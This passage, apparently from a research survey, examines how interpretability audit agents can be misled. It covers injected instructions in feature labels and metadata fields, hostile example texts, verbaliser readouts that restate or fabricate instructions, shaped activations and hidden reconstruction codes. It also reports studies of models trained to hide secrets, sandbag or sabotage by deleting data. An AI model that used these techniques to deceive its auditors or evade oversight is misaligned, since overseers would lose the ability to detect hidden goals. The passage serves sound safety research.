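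OpenAI's files for GPT-2 have a similar weakness. They list each neuron's five strongest texts first, and simply predicting activity on those five gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which were made from the labels.

These results don't show that the scoring models relied on such clues. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, and in the few Neuronpedia cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the scorers rarely made the same mistake. Chen also built a set of texts without the positional clue. On these, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features, so it was using the labels. Chen also did not find that the clue changed which features scored best. The scores therefore carry some information about labels,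 but a figure such as 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score.

The score of a single feature is even less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different random samples of text. In the smaller of their two models, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. The ten highest-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Discarding low-scoring labels to remove manipulated ones would therefore remove many unmanipulated labels, and might leave a manipulated one in place by chance.

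High scores are also rare. Bills and colleagues found that the vast majority of their labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. They warned that even those labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the labels describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels from the same collection, and Chen cites it as evidence that a label can score well and still fail to describe how the neuron affects the model's output. In a collection like this, a deliberately false label written to score highly would look more trustworthy than nearly all the others.

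### Labels written to mislead

In a 2023 paper that also tested injections on graders, Lermen and Kvapil gave a small example of how an injection could exploit this gap. They wrote a label by hand that described a neuron as responding to words about Japanese culture, then added a clause telling the simulator to expect words about deception this time instead. A person skimming the label might have concluded that the neuron responded to Japanese culture. But when they gave the label to GPT-4 with a sentence about tricking someone, GPT-4 predicted an activation of 8 for "trick".

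This example is only an illustration. Lermen and Kvapil never ran the pipeline because OpenAI's published notebooks for it didn't work at the time. There was no real neuron behind the label, no explainer chose to write it, and nobody calculated a score. Anyone reading the label could also see the added clause. GPT-4 read an encoded version of the clause in a separate conversation, but they didn't try that version in a simulation. They left it to others to test whether a model could hide instructions in a label from people while the simulator still understood them.

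Two years later, Lermen and colleagues found that language models instructed to mislead could write labels that hid what harmful features did but scored about as well as reference labels.

The explainer is normally a different model from the target and has no obvious reason to protect it, but that changes when the target explains itself. Paulo and colleagues mention cheaper methods in which the target also writes the explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their own answers would change if part of the input were removed, and reports evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. In an audit, however, the training that gave the target its hidden behaviour may also affect how it explains that behaviour. Activation verbalisers that begin as copies of the target raise the same concern.

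### An injection through a metadata field

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes an attack on an explanation meant for a human operator. The system being explained is a program, not a language model. It keeps a running estimate of German electricity demand and raises or lowers generation in response. After each step, a language model receives the program's old and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and writes one sentence explaining that action.

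The attacker controls a single text field, which records where each reading came from. They can't alter the numbers or see the system prompt. This could happen if someone compromised a data supplier or registered as one.

Raval and colleagues tried five standard types of injection on three explainers. One type worked on GPT-4o, two on Claude 3 Opus and four on Gemini. The one that worked on all three made the explainer repeat information from earlier in its prompt, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity. Disguising the injected text as structured data failed on all three.

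These counts are too weak to treat as success rates. In one table, success means working in a majority of attempts, but another table reports one trial per combination of attack and model. A chart of the same results disagrees with the first table in places. Raval and colleagues call this the softest of their findings. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also both date from 2024. The test does show that text in a minor field can get into a model's explanation even when nobody asked the model to read that field for instructions. An interpretability tool might create the same vulnerability by listing a title or source beside each example text.

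The explainers also passed on false evidence that contained no instructions. Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten hours, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations written during that time contained any doubt about the readings. The shift may have been too small to expect anyone to notice, and the researchers did not compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm.

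In another test, they picked 20 steps for each explainer where the program had acted in the wrong direction by its own criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of the 20, and Gemini in 19. The explainers had been prompted to say why the program chose the action, which assumes there was a good reason.

Labelling prompts make a similar assumption. Paulo and colleagues ask their explainer to describe the patterns in a set of examples, and tell it that it needn't mention uninformative examples. An explainer given such a prompt may well describe a pattern where there isn't one. Scoring catches much of this. When Paulo and colleagues tested how well labels could be used to identify activating texts, the median score was 0.54 for an autoencoder with random weights, which is close to guessing, and 0.74 for a trained one.

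### Example texts that contain instructions

The design of these tools creates some hazards that no one has measured. First, a pipeline chooses as examples the texts to which a feature responds most strongly, so an agent that looks up an instruction-related feature will receive the most instruction-like passages in the whole collection all at once.

Features of this kind do seem to exist. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes how the internal activity of several models changed when researchers added optimised gibberish that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, a feature for fulfilling encoded requests was among the three whose activations changed most, and its activation had already changed before the model wrote anything. If the text collection contained attacks like these, they would plausibly be among that feature's top examples.

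Models other than the agent also read these fragments. Paulo and colleagues put each fragment into the explainer's prompt whole, with markers around the active tokens. In their published guidelines, they tell the explainer to be concise and not to mention the markers, but not what to do if an example contains a command. The scoring model then reads example texts too. The researchers intended it to see fresh ones, but Chen found that the current version of delphi, a widely used open-source pipeline, reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. This inflates scores, and it would also let one hostile passage influence both the model that writes a label and the model that checks it.

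Neuronpedia's stored examples for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, enough for a short command but not for an elaborate false story. Its newer examples for Gemma 2 are 127 tokens long, enough for a full paragraph. The longer examples are probably riskier because they have more room for attacks that fit the agent's task, the kind that worked best on strong models in other settings.

An attacker would have to get text into the collection and have the pipeline select it. The text would first have to activate the feature, which may not be difficult. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in one version of Gemma 3, certain tokens were usually enough to activate the features under study, whatever the surrounding text. The passage would then have to outrank every other text in the collection that activates the feature, or be drawn at random. Paulo and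 colleagues sampled from 10 million tokens, so a single planted document would rarely be chosen for a common feature. It would have a better chance with a rare one, and features linked to a hidden behaviour may well be rare.

### Labels that many agents share

The second hazard is that researchers publish their labels and others reuse them, because labelling a large dictionary takes some effort. The company Goodfire released the Llama dictionary that Sheshadri and colleagues used, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in finding models that underperform on purpose, used it too. On the test questions, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model had a label about an assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, but none of the answers contained an explicit refusal.

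That label could be wrong, too narrow, or right about something that never affected the answers, and nobody using the dictionary can tell which from the label alone. If ten agents read the same bad label and reach the same conclusion, their agreement adds little. Combining the findings of parallel investigators helped in Anthropic's audits, but it would not correct errors that come from a shared dictionary.

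Even unintended mistakes in published labels can matter for safety. Lermen and colleagues cite a case, reported by Jones in 2024, of a feature labelled "Portuguese events" in a public dictionary. Switching the feature off reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They think a deceptive AI is an unlikely explanation for the wrong label, but an agent checking the model for dangerous capabilities would have passed over the feature either way.

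Someone would need to control the explainer, the text collection or the database to plant a hostile label. A target model can't do it alone if the dictionary was finished before the audit, so a hostile label is less likely than a hostile reply, but its damage would last longer. In AuditBench, a filtering model reads the labels before the agent does, so a single hostile label could influence two models in every run. Labels can also become training data. The system in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) learns to explain features by reproducing reference explanations, and a model trained on bad ones could keep repeating the error after someone had corrected the database.

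The harm a bad label does depends on how the agent uses it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, writes its own labels from a feature's strongest examples and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This protects the study against a bad label, but less so against hostile examples, because it sometimes takes the examples from Neuronpedia too.

An agent can also test a label by measurement. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one method, which is to have a model write new texts from the label and check whether the feature responds to them. The explaining component of InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, works similarly. It writes test cases, including some meant to break its hypothesis, runs them through the real autoencoder, and revises the explanation until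 it is at least 80% accurate or the rounds run out. A message to the simulator would have no effect here, since the activations are real. However, a language model still criticises the results between rounds, and text in the label could sway that model.

In the Portuguese task of SAEScientist-Bench, such tests distinguished three candidate features that could all reasonably have been labelled "Portuguese". Tan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna's choice had an activation of 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings and zero on a Portuguese request to book a restaurant table. The experts' choice responded to both, but most strongly to an English text about the Portuguese language. GPT-5.6 Sol's choice responded weakly to both Portuguese texts and not at all to the English text or a Spanish translation. Sol found these differences by writing a few short texts and measuring the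 responses, so a label's author had no chance to influence the result.

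## Text decoded from the target model's activations

An activation verbaliser writes new text each time an agent uses it, from an activation the target model has just computed, so nobody can check the wording in advance. The target therefore has more influence over this text than over a feature label, which exists before the audit begins and is the same for every agent that looks it up.

The two main kinds of verbaliser are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without being asked a question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.8 during its training used autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither its prompt nor its output mentioned.

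### Activation oracles

An activation oracle receives the target's activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from the same model they wanted to study. In the museum audit, the agent might choose three activations from the chatbot's answer about the harbour scene and ask whether the chatbot believes the painting is genuine. The oracle's prompt would contain the number of the layer the activations came from, three question marks as placeholders, and the agent's question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

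h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖.

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, vᵢ is the target's activation, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as hᵢ and preserves only the direction of vᵢ, so a target could not strengthen its signal by producing a larger activation.

The oracle learns to read these vectors by training on about a million examples. In these, it answers questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant is using, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues never trained it on activations from fine-tuned models, but it could still read some of them. On models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%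 for the best earlier interpretability method.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbaliser (AV), which turns an activation h into a text z, with a reconstructor (AR), which reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that the AV writes for h.

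They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, its FVE would be 0.70. The autoencoders typically started at 0.3 to 0.4, after learning to imitate summaries by Claude, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 through reinforcement learning.

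This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Starting from summaries prevented this, and a penalty on drift during training helps keep the text readable.

### Words from the target's context

A verbaliser can describe an activation by guessing the text that produced it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this problem text inversion. The oracle reconstructs the words around the activation and answers from those, as any reader of the text could. This makes oracles hard to evaluate, because one can score well without revealing anything about the target's internal reasoning. Text in the target's context can also reach the interpretability agent this way, as a readout of the target's activations.

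Suppose a visitor posts a review of the museum that includes an instruction for language models. The chatbot retrieves the review while answering the agent but doesn't mention it in its reply. The agent then queries a verbaliser at a position shortly after the review, and the readout restates the instruction. A filter on the chatbot's replies would miss the instruction. The agent also has no sign that a visitor wrote it, because it appears in a description of the chatbot's internal state.

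Oracle training encourages this kind of restatement, since many of the examples reward the oracle for recovering a system prompt or nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that received an encoded instruction with each ordinary question and had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.

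This result would help an auditor, but it also means that an instruction written in code, which the target kept out of its replies, could reach the reader in plain English. The target was following the instruction, so its activations probably represented it strongly. An instruction the target read but ignored might be harder to recover.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, built a method around text inversion. Their system tries to rebuild a text of up to 64 tokens from the single activation at its end, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the answers scored 0.59 out of 1 on questions about the main idea and 0.62 on questions about details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle. The system also recovered the general intent of harmful requests better than earlier verbalisers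 did, although it had not trained on that kind of text. One activation can therefore carry much of a short message, and a more accurate verbaliser may pass on more of an injected message.

Copying text from the target model's context also satisfies an autoencoder's objective, because the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the copied text. The verbalisers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues copied sentences only occasionally. Their length limit prevents them from copying a long context in full, but an injected instruction can be short enough to fit.

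More training could make copying more common. Bazzani and Mossing found that readouts became less informative about a book's historical period and about the method used to reach a mathematical answer as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced this information. They mention verbatim repetition as one way to satisfy the training objective, but don't show that it caused the decline.

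However, readouts contain more than inverted text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* checks this by comparing secret-keeping models that shared a base model and received identical prompts. The correct secret appeared in the readouts far more often than another model's secret, which appeared at no more than 2.8% of positions. The prompts can't explain that difference, although any hints in the models' own replies might explain part of it.

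Verbalisers often paraphrase, which may also make an injected instruction less effective. In tests by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning worked much less often after another model had rewritten it in ordinary prose. But a paraphrased instruction may still work, because the injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted its task, and a sentence in a readout will usually look relevant to an audit.

The agent can often trace a restated sentence by searching the target's context for it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that invented details are easy to catch by checking the original text, and the same check would reveal a copied instruction. This check would fail if the target had retrieved documents that the agent could not see.

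### Readouts from a shaped activation

Someone could also try to change the readout by shaping the target's activations, without putting the desired words in its context. There is good evidence that readouts respond to such changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested to Claude Opus 4.6's activations during six evaluations. The readouts suggested awareness of a test more often on all six, and less often when the activations were pushed in the opposite direction. Bazzani and Mossing injected vectors for 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B and found that the verbaliser could name injected concepts, more reliably when it read layers close to the injection.

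A verbaliser must respond to the activation to be useful. But in these experiments, researchers changed the activations from outside, whereas a target model would have to change them through its own processing. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tested whether ten models could learn to control their own activations from feedback within a conversation, without changes to their weights. When the sentence was fixed, so that a model could not succeed by writing something different, only Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed significant control. The feedback came from numerical readouts, and moving a number up or down is much easier than making a verbaliser produce a chosen sentence.

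Training probably gives a model more control over its activations than feedback in a conversation does. The same study cites McGuinness and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts and found that it could also evade monitors it had not encountered before. A developer trying to hide something from an audit is therefore a more plausible source of shaped activations than a model acting alone.

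A small test in *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?* came closer to planting a readout. It got a verbaliser to give the opposite explanation for an activation while preserving the model's original behaviour. The evidence is informal, and the verbaliser produced a false description rather than a command to its reader.

Whoever trains the target might also influence the verbaliser, because an autoencoder starts from the target's weights. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that a simple fixed message would not survive training. In one experiment, the verbaliser first learned from summaries that all ended with the same added sentence, which the post calls the Carthage addendum. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from every explanation in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. According to the post, this happened because a constant sentence doesn't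 help the reconstructor identify a particular activation and uses up some of the 150-token limit. The next experiment, "I love Carthage", blended sentiments into the explanation itself to test whether they were harder to remove.

Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that prompting a target model could lead some white-box audit methods, which examine a model's internals, to confident wrong answers. Those methods used feature descriptions and lists of tokens similar to an activation, not verbalisers. Daniels and colleagues tested each method separately and expect deception to be harder to sustain when an auditor combines several.

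### Hallucination and vagueness

A readout can mislead an agent even without an attacker, because it can contain instruction-like text that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The verbaliser's explanation pointed to a rhyme with "rabbit", which was how the model finished the couplet. But the explanation also quoted someone asking for help to fix a poem, although the prompt contained no such request.

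The verbalisers made false claims about the target's input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These comparisons cover only claims about the input, which a grader can check against the text. Claims about the target's reasoning are harder to verify, so Anthropic reads the explanations mainly for themes and uses other methods to try to confirm what they suggest.

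Repetition across readouts would be a poor safeguard against text inversion. If several activations carried the same instruction from the target's context, that instruction might recur in their readouts just as a true claim would.

An agent's question can shape the errors an oracle makes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about the target's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those of an autoencoder, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

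Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. In a test for sycophancy, this kept accuracy at 0.50, no better than guessing, although the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. An agent that asked such an oracle whether the museum chatbot was hiding anything, and read only the answer, could wrongly conclude that the chatbot wasn't, even when the probabilities showed signs of concealment.

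Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle by changing its training. They wrote new questions that were hard to answer from the text alone, added activations from more layers, used text that the target had written itself, and increased the strength of the injected activations. With these changes, a score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a score for giving specific answers, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions at first made the oracle invent more details, which they attribute to its answers becoming more specific.

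Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree can also reduce hallucination. In the secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues required at least 80% agreement among ten samples, 94.3% of accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Requiring agreement filters out random inventions but probably not errors with a stable cause, such as a shaped activation, because every sample comes from the same activation.

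Bazzani and Mossing tried to make an autoencoder's explanations more truthful by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during training. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. Using it only for the last 50 steps made them more accurate without making them vague or hedged, although the verbaliser also became less sensitive to injected concepts. A vague readout is less likely to give the agent a specific false belief, but it also gives the agent less to investigate.

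### Blind spots

A verbaliser can also fail to report something it has information about. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained separate oracles on the activations of the different versions. Training an oracle on a model's activations made it worse, not better, at reporting the word that model was hiding.

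The table shows the results for models trained only on secret-keeping conversations in which they gave helpful hints. A separate language model judged whether an answer was close in meaning to the secret word.

| Activations used to train the oracle | Named the exact word | Gave the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| From the original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
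| From a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 made it more likely to say the word. When oracles trained on a model hiding "leaf" read a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", they also gave "leaf" a low probability but gave "moon" a much higher one, so the blind spot was specific to the word present during their training.

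Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact cause. The oracle may learn to ignore a word hidden in every activation because the word never helps it distinguish one training answer from another. Something similar may have happened to the Carthage addendum, which also carried no information about individual activations. A hidden goal that affects all of a target's activations could be easy to overlook for the same reason.

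The study used one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result with an autoencoder. Its explanations generally mentioned a misaligned model's hidden motive more often as training went on, even though they had initialised the verbaliser from that model. The two methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results suggest that the choice of training model can affect what a verbaliser reports. An oracle with a blind spot would mislead an agent by omitting a finding, so there would be no suspicious text to alert the agent.

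### What a good reconstruction can't confirm

An autoencoder gives each explanation a reconstruction score. Zhao and colleagues warn that this score may reflect only the explanation's general gist, so an agent that uses it as a measure of truth may not be confirming individual claims. In an audit by Dingeto, which they cite, the rebuilt activations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims. The true share may be higher, because the audit could miss some. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time.

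Dingeto also built small synthetic tests in which the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor used to rebuild the activation. Between 53% and 89% of these coded claims affected the original reconstructor's result, compared with between 8% and 23% for a separately trained reconstructor. Other readers, including an interpretability agent, could not tell that such a statement was a code and would take it at face value.

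Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so this test might miss codes like Dingeto's. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims reliably.

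*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a conjecture to explain these weaknesses. Descriptions of two different activations usually differ in many places, so the reconstructor can easily tell them apart. If only one claim changes, a reconstructor that responds smoothly to its input will rebuild nearly the same activation whether the claim is true or false. A high score would then show that an explanation fits this activation better than others, but not that each sentence in it is correct.

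The score is even less reliable when someone is deliberately trying to inflate it. In another of Dingeto's tests, an adversary edited explanations to include lies while keeping the score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have caused. Anyone who could influence an explanation in this way could give an agent false evidence with a reassuring score.

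### The distance from hijacking

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an instruction in a target model's activations taking control of an agent. In 2023, Lermen and Kvapil named this kind of attack as a subject for future work. The auditors in a study by Daniels and colleagues answered their assigned question incorrectly but did not switch to a different task, which makes this a case of false evidence.

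To hijack an agent through a verbaliser, an attacker would need the target's activation to represent an instruction, the verbaliser to express it in usable words, and the agent's backbone to obey it. Karvonen and colleagues have shown that an oracle can recover a hidden instruction, and separate tests on tool-using agents show that backbones sometimes obey commands in tool results. No published experiment appears to combine the two.

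The hidden instruction that the oracle recovered was also in the target's prompt. Producing an instruction by shaping activations alone would be considerably harder, because verbalisers often get specific details wrong, and one would have to reproduce enough of the message for the agent to act on. A false finding could require only that the verbaliser answer a yes-or-no question wrongly or omit a single word, and current verbalisers already make both mistakes by accident.

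Avoiding verbalisers would make audits less effective, since Anthropic's auditors found a planted motive 12% to 15% of the time with autoencoder readouts and less than 3% of the time without them. Researchers could measure the risk from restated text without building a target with its own goals. They could place a harmless instruction in the target's context and give the agent only the readouts, not the context or the target's replies. Comparing the agent's actions with those in otherwise identical runs without the instruction would show whether the instruction had passed through the verbaliser and whether the agent had followed it.

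## Telling manipulation from ordinary error

If the museum agent wrongly reports that the chatbot conceals nothing about the collection, the chatbot may have misled it, or the agent may have missed the evidence on its own. The report would look the same either way. The agent makes ordinary mistakes very often, so wrong findings suggest manipulation only when they are more frequent than those mistakes would explain.

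### How often agents miss a planted behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 AuditBench targets by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. They implanted the behaviour in each target with either sample conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained half the targets on confessions rewritten to remove the admission. For the other half, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a more effective method that also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

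The agent audited every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it named the planted behaviour in only 35.5% of runs, even though a match with any of its ten predictions counted as a success. The targets had learned to withhold confessions, which probably explains some of the failures, but nobody had trained them to give the agent instructions. The table shows the overall success rates for nine of the 13 sets.

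| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
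| Saved Petri conversations and their summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a passage without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Both can reveal what the target has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

The agent's success also depended heavily on which behaviour it had to find. With chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's saved conversations, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. It would therefore be unremarkable for an agent with only chat to miss the deference, but repeatedly missing the concern for animals would need an explanation.

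AuditBench can't measure how often an agent reports a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because every target has one. A run can also count as successful even if it includes nine wrong predictions.

### When more evidence makes an audit worse

A tool can reveal the right evidence without leading the agent to the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of the three reasons they suggest is that agents neglect some tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never used it. Another is that some tools produce noise. Steering targets towards honesty made them admit to misalignment they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these admissions.

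Agents can also have good evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The feature tool returned a directly relevant label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Whether a tool helped depended on how the target was trained. On targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the agent went from succeeding in 1 of 16 runs to 8 with a list of active features and 14 with an activation oracle. On targets trained with KTO, the same group of tools lowered the success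 rate by 3.5 percentage points if the behaviour came from documents and by 3.8 if it came from conversations. On the KTO targets that learned from conversations, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better.

A likely explanation is that every tool produces some false leads, and the agent can write only a fixed number of tokens, so pursuing them leaves less room for ordinary questions. On an easy target, a tool may provide enough good leads to make up for this. If training against confession weakens the good leads but not the false ones, the tool leaves the agent worse off. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that the noisiest tools lowered success even on the easiest targets, by 11 points for steering towards honesty and by 5 for Petri's conversations.

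Manipulation through activations is hard to recognise from success rates. AuditBench found that agents could do worse after gaining access to a secretive target's internals, even though nobody had trained the targets to deceive interpretability tools. A similar decline in another study might mean that the target is sending the agent false evidence, but it might also be ordinary error.

### An accident that looked like an injection

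Ordinary faults can also produce text that looks hostile. After training the first version of their targets, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the target finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user, sometimes with a new request. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for an injection, because faking a user message is a natural way to make a command look authoritative.

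The cause was an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. All but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from KTO targets, which helped reveal the source. Someone auditing a single KTO target could not have seen that pattern. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the targets and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected target, the share of sampled responses affected fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

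The invented messages could still have influenced the agent, whatever their cause, so an investigator who finds such text has to check both whether it changed the finding and what caused the target to write it.

### Agreement with published explanations

One way to test an interpretability agent is to give it a problem that human researchers have already solved. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task, such as working out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people. They compared their agent with a one-shot system that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, to explain each component in a single pass from the results of a fixed set of experiments. GPT-5 judged which published explanation each answer matched.

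The two systems performed about equally well, and neither consistently matched the experts. By this measure, therefore, the agent gained no clear advantage from designing its own experiments, although the measure did not account for how well it had tested its conclusions.

Agreement with the experts is also weak proof that a system understood its evidence. When the researchers asked Claude about one of the circuits without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their functions from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. The published answers may also be unreliable. One paper described a component as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 passages, the component attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

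To see whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly rearranged version of itself:

(1 − α) × original + α × rearranged.

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and completely scrambled at α = 1. On the circuit that Claude had memorised, accuracy barely changed at low values of α but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the results, though it may have helped when the noise was moderate.

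Memorisation would also distort a test of manipulation. An agent that has memorised the answer may repeat it regardless of what the target model outputs, and so appear to resist false evidence. The same agent might be much easier to mislead about a model that nobody has studied.

### Failures with a verbaliser

Verbalisers raise the success rate of some audits, but most audits still fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's figures, agents with autoencoder readouts but no training data missed the model's motive at least 85% of the time.

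More information did not always help here either. Some agents could search the target's pretraining data, which included invented documents about the reward-model errors. They often found these documents almost immediately, and the verbaliser added nothing or even distracted them. Agents that could also search the data from later stages of training did worse, even though that data was real and relevant. They seemed to assume that the problem had started in those stages and mostly searched there, which led them away from the answer.

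### What one automated auditor left out

Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. The other two were benign. A human researcher who did not know which models were which used the automated agent's results to classify all five correctly within two hours. He gave each sabotage-trained model a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each benign model one below 50%.

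On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, and it almost always identified the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts. But it left this evidence out of its overall report, and the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. The person found the missing evidence by reading transcripts with high scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

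The evidence was probably lost when thousands of transcripts were combined, many of which showed milder, erratic misbehaviour. If these saboteurs had been trying to manipulate the agent, the same loss might have looked like successful manipulation. The benign models also misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs unaided if they had been compared with that version. An agent's apparent reliability can therefore depend on which benign model researchers compare with the saboteur.

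### Removing text or changing the reader

A researcher who audits a real target doesn't know the right answer, but can repeat the audit with one thing changed. Suppose the museum chatbot claims in one reply that an earlier audit cleared it. The researcher could restart the agent from just before that reply, with only the claim deleted. If the agent then reports concealment much more often, the claim affected the finding.

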